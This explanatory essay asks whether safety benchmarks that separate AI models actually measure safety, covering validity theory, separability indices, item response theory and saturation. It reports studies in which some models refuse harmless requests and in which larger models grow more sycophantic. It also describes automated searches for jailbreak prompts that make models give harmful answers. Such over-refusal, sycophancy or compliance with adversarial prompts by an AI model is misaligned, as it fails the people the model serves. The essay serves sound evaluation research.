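# Does a benchmark that separates AI models on safety also measure safety?

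## What a safety score is meant to show

A safety benchmark is a standardised test for AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It has a fixed set of prompts or scenarios, a way of marking each response, and a rule for combining the marks into a score. Typical prompts ask for help with a cyberattack, a poison or a campaign of harassment, and the score measures how often the model refuses. Such scores now influence pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards (the fact sheets developers publish with their models), as Stewart, Botter and colleagues note in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

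Benchmark builders usually want a test that separates models, meaning that it reliably gives them widely different scores. A test on which every model gets the same score doesn't help someone choose between them. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued for decades about whether separation shows that a test works, and most of the concepts for judging a safety benchmark come from them.

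Take an invented table of results:

| Model | Safety score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A | 94 |
| B | 83 |
| C | 71 |
| D | 58 |

Suppose that a second run moves each score by a point or two at most. The gaps between the four models are then repeatable, but they may not reflect the differences in safety that a reader cares about. Someone choosing a homework helper for a school concludes that A is the safest of the four, and may well be right. But A could also be a model that refuses anything containing the word "kill", including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. D might lose most of its points for reciting song lyrics, which matters to music publishers but hardly at all to the school. C might score lower because it writes longer replies and the grader marks long replies more harshly.

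### From replies to a number

Each prompt or scenario in a benchmark is called an item. Developers write the items, collect them from older datasets or generate them with a model. Any kind of harm that the items don't cover has no effect on the score.

The scorer turns a model's response into a result. It can be a text-matching rule that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it is now more often a judge model, a second language model that grades the response against a written rubric. In the HELM Safety leaderboard's version of HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, two judge models grade every response on a five-point rubric, and the leaderboard averages the grades.

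With grades like these, someone has to decide how good a reply must be to pass. Suppose the five grades run from 0 (fully harmful) to 1 (fully safe) in steps of 0.25. On 100 items, one model gets 80 replies graded 1 and 20 graded 0, while another gets 60 graded 1 and 40 graded 0.75. The second model has the higher average grade, 0.90 to 0.80. If only a grade of 1 counts as a pass, the first model leads on the same replies, with 80 passes to 60.

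The rule for combining results into one score also affects which model ranks higher. Suppose half the items are requests for dangerous instructions and half are requests for copyrighted text. Model X passes 95% of the first half and 65% of the second; model Y passes 70% and 90%. With equal weights, both score 80. If the dangerous requests count for three quarters of the score, X leads by 87.5 to 75, and if the copyright requests do, Y leads by 85 to 72.5. Whoever chooses the weights is therefore judging which harms matter more.

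### Construct, reliability and validity

The construct is the attribute that people want a score to measure. Here it is called "safety", but the items in the example come closer to measuring something narrower, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Much of the confusion about benchmarks starts when people read a score for the narrow construct as a score for the broad one.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical theory of testing, treats an observed score as a true score (the average over very many repetitions) plus random error. It then defines a coefficient:

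reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

This coefficient depends on which models take the test. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and so a variance of 4. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the coefficient is 100 ÷ 104, or about 0.96. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, it is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20, even though the test is equally precise in both cases. Woodson argues in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that the classical statistics for items and whole tests, including validity coefficients, depend heavily on the sample of people who supplied the data.

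It is also easy to measure the wrong thing with high reliability. A scorer that counted the letters in each reply would give the same replies the same scores every time.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct for a stated use. Most testing specialists now use the word in roughly this way, but the definition reflects one position in a long dispute about what validity is.

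### Three accounts of validity

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the simplest account of validity. A test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. Both conditions are true or false regardless of whether anyone has collected evidence. If models have no general tendency to refuse harmful requests, only unrelated habits, then no benchmark measures that tendency. If the tendency exists but a benchmark's scores vary because of reply length, the benchmark measures something else.

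Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues at length, mainly against the idea that a test is valid to the extent that it correlates with the right thing. The loudness of thunder correlates almost perfectly with the brightness of the lightning, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but an instrument that measures the thunder does not measure the lightning. Similarly, bathroom scales do not measure height, even though height and weight correlate at about 0.80.

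Borsboom also gives the example of measuring rods of equal length with an accurate metre stick. Every reading is the same, so the readings have no correlation with length within this set. Under a correlational theory of validity, the metre stick would therefore not be valid for these rods, which is absurd. Under the causal account, it is valid because the readings would differ if the rods differed in length. A test can therefore be valid for a group that it does not separate.

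Samuel Messick, of the American testing organisation ETS, took a much broader view. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. Validity is therefore a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. Messick names two ways that meaning can go wrong and thinks both occur in every assessment.

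Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the construct. A refusal benchmark with only single-message conversations would be an example if the concern is people who keep pressing a model over twenty messages until it complies.

Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. In Messick's school examples, a history test with needlessly hard prose gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a reading test built on a famous passage gives pupils who already know it scores that are too high. A safety benchmark might have the same problem if it includes a harmful request in a rare language, because a weak model that cannot understand the request would pass by replying with harmless nonsense.

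Messick describes this unwanted variance as *reliable*. Adding items or repeating the test reduces random error but not this variance, because the weak model fails to understand the rare language every time. The variance separates models as consistently as real differences in safety would, so a larger and more repeatable gap between two models does not rule it out.

Evidence from outside the test can rule out rival explanations of a score. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure is distinct from measures of other constructs, and Messick considers it particularly important for ruling out rival explanations. Messick also highly values studies that check for differences expected in advance, such as those between novices and experts, or before and after teaching.

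It is not always obvious which variance is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill at explaining mathematics, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, the ability to see through a disguised request could count as part of safety or as reading comprehension. Someone has to define what the construct includes and defend that definition, because the question can't be settled statistically.

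Michael Kane's account starts from what people want to do with a score. In Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, an interpretation is an argument that leads from test scores to statements or decisions, and to validate it is to judge how plausible the argument is. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, keeps to this: what one validates is a proposed interpretation or use, so a new use needs a new argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, lists the four inferences that such an argument usually contains, and they fit the school's choice of model A quite well:

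- Scoring: the judge model marked A's replies correctly.
- Generalisation: A would have scored about 94 on other items of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: A will also refuse harmful requests when real pupils type them, in their own words.
- Implications: A is the right model for the school, which also depends on how often it refuses harmless homework questions.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Separation between models is mainly evidence about generalisation, and only partial evidence, because a large gap on these items may vanish on the next set. It provides almost no evidence about extrapolation.

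### Where the accounts disagree

The sharpest dispute is over whether validity is a property of interpretations, as Messick and Kane hold, or of tests, as Borsboom holds. The dissertation argues for Borsboom's view with a deliberately absurd example, the "number test", in which people only write down a number between 70 and 130. The proposed interpretation is that the scores measure no psychological attribute. The evidence for this is excellent, so on the first view the interpretation is valid, even though the test is worthless. One could object that nobody had such interpretations in mind. Borsboom answers that the only interpretations of interest then have the form "test X measures attribute Y", and that calling one of those valid adds nothing to calling it true.

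They also disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, holds that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none" and can grow or shrink with new findings. For Borsboom, the attribute either causes the variation in scores or it doesn't, and only our evidence comes in degrees. Messick and Kane differ over how much evidence is enough. *Reflections on a framework for validation* reads Messick as implying that every kind of evidence is always necessary, which would make validation a monumental job, while Kane asks only for the evidence that the particular argument needs. Messick saw a danger in Kane's approach. Kane had worked through an argument for a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick pointed out that the argument never examined the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills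 make up for weakness in others. An argument for a safety score can easily leave the same gap, because good behaviour on harassment can make up for bad behaviour on bioweapons.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "validity" should mean. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguish what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone could know that it is, how to investigate it, and when to use the scores. Messick and Kane mostly address the last three questions. Hathcoat, who describes the dispute, likewise separates claims about which attributes are real from claims about what evidence would justify believing in those attributes.

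The difference matters in practice for scores that add up many kinds of harm. Borsboom would say that such a total, like a socioeconomic status score that combines income, education and neighbourhood, is an index and not a measurement. The choice of ingredients for an index is a matter of convention and usefulness, and only the individual ingredients can be judged valid or invalid. Kane's approach lets someone defend the total for a particular purpose if they also defend the weights. It seems more workable for a buyer or regulator who has to act on a total. But anyone who says that one model *is safer* than another, and means a property of the models, still has to answer Borsboom's question about what that property is and whether it produced the scores. Separation alone does not establish validity on any of the three accounts.

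### Tests that rank and tests that check

Educational testing has also long distinguished norm-referenced tests from criterion-referenced tests. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) gives the usual definitions. A norm-referenced test, or ranking test, identifies a person's performance relative to others who took the same test. A criterion-referenced test, or standard-based test, identifies a person's status relative to a standard of performance set beforehand.

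The psychologist Robert Glaser made the distinction famous in 1963. According to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, a later retrospective from an educators' association, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods designed chiefly to compare them with one another. He came to doubt that such methods suited situations where instruction had succeeded. If every trainee has learned the job, the air force needs to know that each of them can do it, and a ranking doesn't show that. *Setting Standards* similarly says that the newer kind of test is meant to describe what students know or have accomplished rather than their relative standing.

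James Popham and T. R. Husek pointed out in 1969 that a ranking test needs scores to vary, while a standard-based test does not, because the meaning of a score doesn't depend on anyone else's. The usual statistics for picking good items favor those that some people pass and others fail, so they can mislead the builder of a standard-based test. For example, if everyone passes a driving test after a good course of lessons, a builder who wants scores to vary would delete the item on stopping at red lights, since no candidate gets it wrong, and keep the one on an obscure road sign. The new test would separate the candidates better but be a worse check on whether they can drive.

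Woodson rightly objected, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, that this argument judges items by the statistics of one sample. If everyone passes a driving test, they may all be able to drive, or the examiner may be passing people regardless of skill. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so the test must also be given to people who cannot drive. If they fail, the test works, and the lack of spread among trained drivers reflects well on their lessons. If they pass too, the test does not measure driving ability. A standard-based test therefore doesn't need spread within the group at hand, but it must be able to produce different results across the full range of people it is supposed to tell apart.

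People use safety benchmarks to rank models, for example by how reliably they refuse, and to check each model against a standard, for example whether it will give a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent. They often don't say which they are doing. In the nerve-agent check, the best possible outcome is that every model passes. Testers would say that such a benchmark has reached saturation, which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, define as a reduced range for telling apart the models of interest. Saturation is a defect in a benchmark meant for ranking, but in the nerve-agent check it may be what everyone hoped for, as long as a model without safety training would have failed.

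### Three terms that sound alike

Item discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing a single item rises with the underlying attribute, near the level where a model passes it half the time. Discriminative power, or separation, is how widely and dependably a whole benchmark separates the models in a particular pool. Discriminant evidence is evidence that a measure of one construct does not simply duplicate a measure of another.

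A benchmark can discriminate well between models and still lack discriminant evidence, despite the similar names. Suppose every item in a safety benchmark really tests how well a model understands complicated instructions. The items could all have high discrimination because understanding strongly affects which models pass, and the benchmark could have high discriminative power because models differ a lot in understanding. But its scores would also rise and fall with scores on any ordinary comprehension test, so it would lack discriminant evidence.

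## How separation between models is measured

A widely used index of separation comes from research on search engines. Researchers in that field run many systems on the same queries and can choose among several formulas for scoring the results. In 2006 Tetsuya Sakai proposed comparing these formulas by how many pairs of systems each one can tell apart. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, give the definition:

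discriminative power = number of system pairs whose scores differ significantly ÷ number of all system pairs

With m systems there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a difference usually counts as significant if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. A formula that separates more pairs is attractive because it needs fewer queries to reach a dependable result. On five collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, Webber and colleagues found that a formula that uses only the top ten results separated 59% of pairs on average, while one that uses the top thousand separated 70%.

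A more practical form of the index is the smallest gap between two systems that can be trusted at a given confidence level. *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (Sakai, 2007) estimated this gap.

Testing each pair of systems separately produces false alarms. The largest of the five collections had 129 systems, which makes 8,256 pairs. At the 5% level, more than 400 of those pairs would look different by chance even if every system were equally good. Sakai therefore says, on the software page of the evaluation project NTCIR (2016), that testing all pairs together is more appropriate.

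Builders of chatbot benchmarks later took up the same idea. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a judge model compares each reply with a baseline model's. They resampled the judgements 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each model's score, and then calculated:

separability = number of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap ÷ number of all model pairs

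For 20 leading models, separability was 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older benchmark with 160 prompts. Yet MT-Bench ranked the models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies (Spearman correlation of 89.9%). Average scores can produce a similar ranking even when most of the gaps between models are small enough to be noise.

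Li and colleagues therefore added a measure, confidence agreement. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate it and agree on the winner, −1 if they both separate it and disagree, and 0 if either can't separate it. MT-Bench's average is 26.6% in their results table but 22.6% in their text. Under the printed definition, agreement should never exceed separability, but Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement of 90.9% does. Perhaps the average covers only the pairs that the votes separate. Either way, MT-Bench is a poor way to tell whether one top model beats another.

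### A score that depends on which way you count

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose an index that also takes account of how large the gaps are. They call it the Discriminability Score (DS):

DS = (standard deviation of scores ÷ mean score) × √(share of pairs more than 0.02 apart)

They consider a DS above 0.4 good and a DS below 0.2 minimal.

Dividing by the mean makes a safety benchmark's DS depend on whether the results are reported as rates of safe or unsafe replies. Suppose four models have safe-reply rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The standard deviation is 0.056, the mean is 0.875 and every pair is more than 0.02 apart, so the DS is about 0.06, which counts as minimal. The same results reported as unsafe-reply rates are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The standard deviation is still 0.056, but the mean is 0.125, so the DS is about 0.45, which counts as good.

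The models, their replies and the gaps between the models are the same in both versions, but the separation scores differ by a factor of 0.875 ÷ 0.125 = 7. The safer the pool is on average, the more a switch to unsafe rates raises the benchmark's separation score. This could easily happen in practice, because papers on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) usually report unsafe rates, while many leaderboards report safe ones.

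Neither the pair-counting indices nor the check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has this problem. The check divides the gap between the best and the median model by the range of possible scores, which gives 0.075 for these four models whichever way one counts.

### Discrimination of single items

To find out which items do the separating, test builders use item response theory, which relates the chance of passing an item to properties of both the model and the item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the two-parameter version:

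P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's level on the attribute, b is the item's difficulty (the level at which a model passes half the time) and a is its discrimination. Take an item with b = 0 and two models at θ = −1 and θ = 1. If a = 2, their chances of passing are 12% and 88%. If a = 0.5, they are 38% and 62%, and telling the models apart would take many such items.

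An item's Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), measures how much it helps to locate a particular model, where p is that model's chance of passing. It is greatest when θ = b. For an item with a = 2, the maximum is 1, but for a model two units above the item's difficulty, p is 98% and the information is only 0.07. Even a sharply discriminating item is therefore nearly useless for locating models far above or below its difficulty.

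Difficulty and discrimination are separate properties. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 17% but a median discrimination of 1.49 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test.

Item discrimination can also help find labeling errors. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels. If strong models fail a question about as often as weak ones do, its answer key is worth rechecking.

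The fitting procedure uses only the record of passes and failures, so θ is whatever best accounts for that record and may not measure safety, even when the items come from a safety benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) more cautiously treats θ as overall performance, meaning that a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of passing every item. The estimates of a and b also depend on which models were tested, so *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) presents its averages of a and b as descriptions of the items together with the models analysed.

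### The same scores in a different order

None of these formulas has a term for how safe the models really are. Take four models, numbered from the safest (1) to the least safe (4), and two invented benchmarks of 400 items each:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark P | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| Benchmark Q | 80 | 50 | 95 | 65 |

On both benchmarks, all six pairs of models differ significantly, none of the confidence intervals overlap, and the DS is 0.23. These indices can't differ between the benchmarks because both have the same set of scores, and the indices ignore which model got which score.

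Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a benchmark's ranking matches the models' order by safety. It is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Benchmark P has the right order, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1. Benchmark Q ranks the four models, from safest to least safe, second, fourth, first and third, so someone who used it to pick the safest model would pick the third safest. Q's ranks differ from the correct ones by 1, 2, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

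The same argument applies to item discrimination. If two models swap their entire records of passes and failures, the estimates of each item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) stay the same, and only the models' ability estimates (θ) change places. So strong separation doesn't guarantee that the scores agree with safety at all. They could even rank the models in exactly the reverse order of safety, a rank correlation of −1. Webber and colleagues made the same point about search engines, noting that a metric that ranked them by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative.

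A high separability figure adds no reason to trust a benchmark's ranking of models on safety. A benchmark full of harmful requests may well rank models in roughly the right order, but the reason to trust that order is the content of the requests and how the scorer grades the responses.

Real benchmarks can also have similar separability but differ in how well they agree with human votes. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard-Auto with four different judge models. Separability ranged only from 81.6% to 87.4%, while the rank correlation with human votes ranged from 70.5% to 95.2%. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the benchmark separated slightly more pairs of models than with Gemini 1.5 Pro (83.7% against 82.1%), but its correlation with human votes was much lower (77.0% against 95.2%). A set of 250 prompts picked at random from real conversations separated 75.6% of pairs, with a rank correlation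 of only 45.5%.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests 18 frontier models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. The model that best distinguished between the levels ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Among three releases of Claude Opus, the one that refused most had the lowest Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These refusal rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests. A benchmark that rewarded refusals of alarming-looking requests could therefore separate these models very well without indicating which ones help with harm.

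### Looking outside the scores

An index can help show whether the order of the models is right only if it uses information from outside the scores. For Arena-Hard-Auto, that information comes from human votes. Qian and colleagues used two other measures alongside the DS and tested all three on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, with 11 models from four families.

Their ranking consistency is the average rank correlation between a benchmark and the others in its domain. They measure this correlation with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders.

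Their other measure, capability alignment, relies on the assumption that a larger model should beat a smaller one from the same family. An inversion occurs when the larger model fails a question that the smaller one answers correctly. The score is e^(−12 × inversion rate), so it is 1 with no inversions and above 0.6 (which they call good) when fewer than about 4% of comparisons are inversions.

They report that high discriminability and high capability alignment rarely occur together. ARC, a set of science questions, has the best alignment (0.87) and the lowest discriminability (0.11). MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, has relatively high discriminability (0.40) but poor alignment (0.36).

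In the paper's own results table, only three of the 15 benchmarks have a DS above 0.4. All three are in mathematics and also have good alignment. The correlation between the two measures across the whole table is about 0.2, which looks more like near-independence than a trade-off. On very hard tests, a small model that answers nothing correctly can't outscore a larger one, so it can't produce an inversion in the alignment score. For a benchmark builder, a high DS is still little help in predicting whether larger models beat smaller ones.

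Larger models usually know more and solve more problems than their smaller siblings, so it is reasonable to expect them to score higher on a capability benchmark. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that larger models are safer, so the same check isn't justified for a safety benchmark.

*HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between model size and resistance to jailbreaks within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, except that the largest models reproduced copyrighted text more often. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that attacks succeeded less often on larger models within the Llama and Qwen families, but that size was a weak proxy for safety across models in general.

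Whether larger models are safer also depends on the kind of risk. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected published trends and found that some improve with model size, some get worse and many are flat or mixed. For instance, jailbreaks that work by piling up examples need fewer examples to succeed on larger models, but larger models are also better calibrated (their confidence more closely matches their accuracy). One study that Canale cites found both directions in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that handle images and text. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, the rate of errors from relying on wording instead of the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

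If a larger model does worse on a safety item than a smaller model from the same family, the item may be faulty or the larger model may really be less safe. A benchmark builder who deleted all such items would lose some of the most important findings.

### Saturation and the model pool

A benchmark has to separate models in order to rank them. If two models score 83 and 81 on 100 items, each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a fresh set of items could easily reverse their order. It would take about 2,800 independent items for a two-point gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the gaps are smaller than the benchmark can resolve, the ranking is partly due to chance, even if the items are well chosen.

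Saturation is the extreme case. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If they are tied well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread out on it again. The paper also gives an index:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

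An index near 1 means the gap among the top five models is tiny compared with the noise. Of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items. Suppose the top five scores on a 400-item test run from 96 down to 94. The saturation index is 0.92 (very high) if the calculation uses 20 items, but 0.18 (low) if it uses all 400. In the paper's sensitivity check, which used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The ordering is therefore more dependable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

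Similar scores can be a good sign, as when every model refuses to help make a nerve agent. They are a problem when the benchmark misses differences that matter. Several of the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* almost never complied with harmful requests, so a test of harmful compliance alone would give them similar scores. But one of them, Llama-3-8B, also refused 11% of harmless requests, which its users would notice.

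The form of the test items can also hide differences. Pal found that strong models failed very few plain harmful requests, but noticeably more when the same requests were placed inside published jailbreak prompts. The order of the models hardly changed, but the plain requests made all of them look safer than they were.

Saturation also depends on which models are tested. Questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, separate small open models widely but hardly separate the best commercial models. The 11 models that Qian and colleagues tested on the 2024 AIME scored between 0% and 53%, and the 2024 test's DS of 0.74 was among the highest in their study. The testing company Vals AI stopped running its own AIME benchmark, which may not use the 2024 questions, on new models because scores had saturated. According to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), the leading model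 had reached 98.13% by April 2026.

Separation is also easy to inflate because it depends on which models are compared. Suppose four models score 97, 96, 96 and 95 on a 400-item safety benchmark. Their confidence intervals all overlap and no two scores are more than two points apart, so separability and the DS are both 0. Adding a model without safety training that scores 20 makes 4 of the 10 pairs separate, because it differs clearly from each of the others. Separability rises to 40% and the DS to 0.24, which is above the "minimal" range, but the benchmark is no better at distinguishing the original four models.

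Search researchers know this effect well. Webber and colleagues note that keeping weak systems in the pool inflates discriminative power, and that some researchers drop the worst quarter to exclude defective systems. In a safety benchmark, though, the weak model serves the same purpose as the people who cannot drive in the driving-test example. Someone checking whether the test can detect an unsafe model should keep it in, while a buyer choosing between the four models should calculate separation without it.

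## What happens when prompts are chosen to spread models apart

Some benchmark builders deliberately choose prompts that separate models. They collect more candidate prompts than they need, run a few models on them, and keep the ones that the models fail or differ on most. This usually produces a harder or more efficient test. But models can fail a prompt, or differ on it, for reasons unrelated to safety, and the selection keeps those prompts too.

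### A search for difficult topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, automated the whole process (they are a different team from the one behind Arena-Hard-Auto). For a subject such as economics, their system works in rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five topics.
2. The system drops topics whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views, to avoid obscure trivia.
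3. GPT-4 Turbo writes 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic, using the relevant Wikipedia articles.
4. A second model answers the questions without the articles, and the system records its accuracy.
5. GPT-4 Turbo receives the list of topics and accuracies so far and proposes five more, with instructions to look for topics that will produce low accuracy.

After eight rounds, the system scores every topic on results from 17 models and picks the one with the highest value of

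J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

It then writes a few hundred more questions on that topic.

Difficulty is 1 minus the best model's accuracy. Separability here is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models, whereas Arena-Hard-Auto uses the share of separated pairs. Novelty is based on a regression that predicts each model's accuracy on the new questions from its accuracy on older tests. It is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

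The researchers set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 because the spreads are small. In economics, the chosen topic's separability of 0.026 contributes 0.26 to J, and its difficulty contributes 0.32.

The search rounds use only accuracy, because measuring novelty or spread requires results from all the models. So AutoBencher searches for hard topics before it measures how well they separate models.

The topic chosen for economics was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth on older economics tests but ranked 15th of 17 models on this one. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model that usually ranked eighth, tied for first.

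### Difficulty is not separation

If every model fails every question, a test has the maximum difficulty of 1 and a spread of 0. More generally, if the best model scores M, the average distance from the mean can't be more than M/2, which happens when half the models score M and the other half score 0. In AutoBencher's terms:

separability ≤ (1 − difficulty) ÷ 2

When the best model scores only 10%, for example, separability is at most 0.05.

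A very easy test also fails to separate models well. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without the Wikipedia articles, the best models answered all of them correctly and separability fell to 0.004.

Between these extremes, making a test harder can increase or reduce the spread. In four of the five subjects, AutoBencher's questions spread the models further apart than existing human-written tests did. In mathematics, its questions were harder than the human-written ones (0.514 against 0.386) but spread the models less (0.122 against 0.178).

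### Searching for requests that models answer

AutoBencher's safety version leaves out novelty and separability. It maximises

attack success rate = 1 − average refusal rate

subject to the constraint that the topic is harmful, which the researchers check by hand. The system doesn't need an answer key, because a refusal always counts as the correct response.

Ten models gave harmful answers to 38% of the prompts from the search, compared with 28% of HarmBench's plain requests. But the search didn't spread the models further apart. On both sets, the models' refusal rates in the paper differ from the mean by 0.18 on average.

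The order of the models did change, with a rank correlation of only 0.66 between the two sets. A likely reason appears when one divides the ten models by whether the search had used them to find weaknesses:

| Average refusal rate | HarmBench | AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|
| Five models used in the search | 82% | 64% |
| Five other models | 61% | 60% |

All five models used in the search refused less often on AutoBencher's prompts than on HarmBench's. GPT-4 Turbo's refusal rate, for example, fell from 90% on HarmBench to 60% on AutoBencher. Of the five models not used in the search, all but GPT-4o refused more often on AutoBencher's prompts, including Llama 3 8B, whose rate rose from 73% to 79%.

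Li, Kaiyom and colleagues note that the Llama models did surprisingly well and suggest that the prompts didn't represent those models' weaknesses. That explanation seems right, and it makes the ranking hard to use. Llama 3 8B looks safer than GPT-4 Turbo on one set of prompts and less safe on the other, and at least part of the reversal probably comes from which models were used to search for the prompts.

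### Testing on models that played no part

A natural remedy is to choose the prompts with one group of models and report results on another. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) did this. It took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used existing automated tools to produce many adversarial versions of each. It then used four small open models as development models to choose 500 of these prompts, and reported its main results on ten other models.

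They want a safety benchmark to meet three criteria:

- Effectiveness is the average attack success rate. They argue that a benchmark with a low rate reveals few weaknesses.
- Separability is the share of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, as in Arena-Hard-Auto. Without it, comparisons between models are inconclusive.
- Diversity has two measures. Coverage is the share of the original requests that appear in the benchmark in some version. Versatility is the share that succeed at least once against a given model, averaged over models. Low diversity would bias the results towards a few kinds of harm.

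The criteria can conflict. The table gives the results for single-message prompts under four ways of choosing them:

| Rule for choosing 500 prompts | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Most successful on the development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Most successful for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| A mixture of the last two | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

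The ten models form 45 pairs. Randomly selected prompts separated 39 of these pairs, while the most successful prompts separated only 32. Zhang and colleagues explain that the differences between models shrink when most prompts succeed against most models. Three of the larger models, for instance, gave harmful answers to 90% to 97% of the prompts.

This trade-off isn't inevitable. In conversations of several messages, choosing the most successful prompts raised both effectiveness, from 46.0% to 77.5%, and separability, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

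The results on new models are better than AutoBencher's. In a larger test with 13 new models, ten had higher attack success rates than the average development model. Removing the Llama or Gemma family from the development models changed the attack success rates against related models by less than two percentage points. Even when the benchmark was rebuilt with none of the original prompts, only four of 45 model pairs switched order.

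A prompt had to work on several development models to rank highly, which probably helps because it favours weaknesses that many models share. But the rebuilt benchmark used the same 200 requests, attack tools and judge as the original, so agreement between the two can't reveal a problem in any of these.

The 81.8% figure also doesn't estimate how often these models give harmful answers in use, because the researchers picked prompts that succeed in eliciting such answers, and users' prompts aren't selected that way.

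### Short tests made of informative items

Researchers also select items so that they can test models with fewer of them. To do this, they use the two-parameter item model to find items with high Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the chance of passing it. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information).

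An item with a = 2 that a model has an even chance of passing provides 1 unit of information, so ten such items give a standard error of about 0.32. An item with a = 0.5 provides only 0.0625 units, so it would take 160 of them to reach the same standard error.

A builder can use the formula to make a fixed short test or an adaptive one. A fixed short test gives every model the same items, chosen to be informative across the whole pool. An adaptive test estimates θ after each response and then gives the most informative remaining item, so different models get different items.

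Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the item model to eight safety benchmarks using responses from up to 192 language models. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the rankings of new models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another refusal test) and OR-Bench-Hard (an over-refusal test), with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This cut the cost of running these benchmarks by 97–99%.

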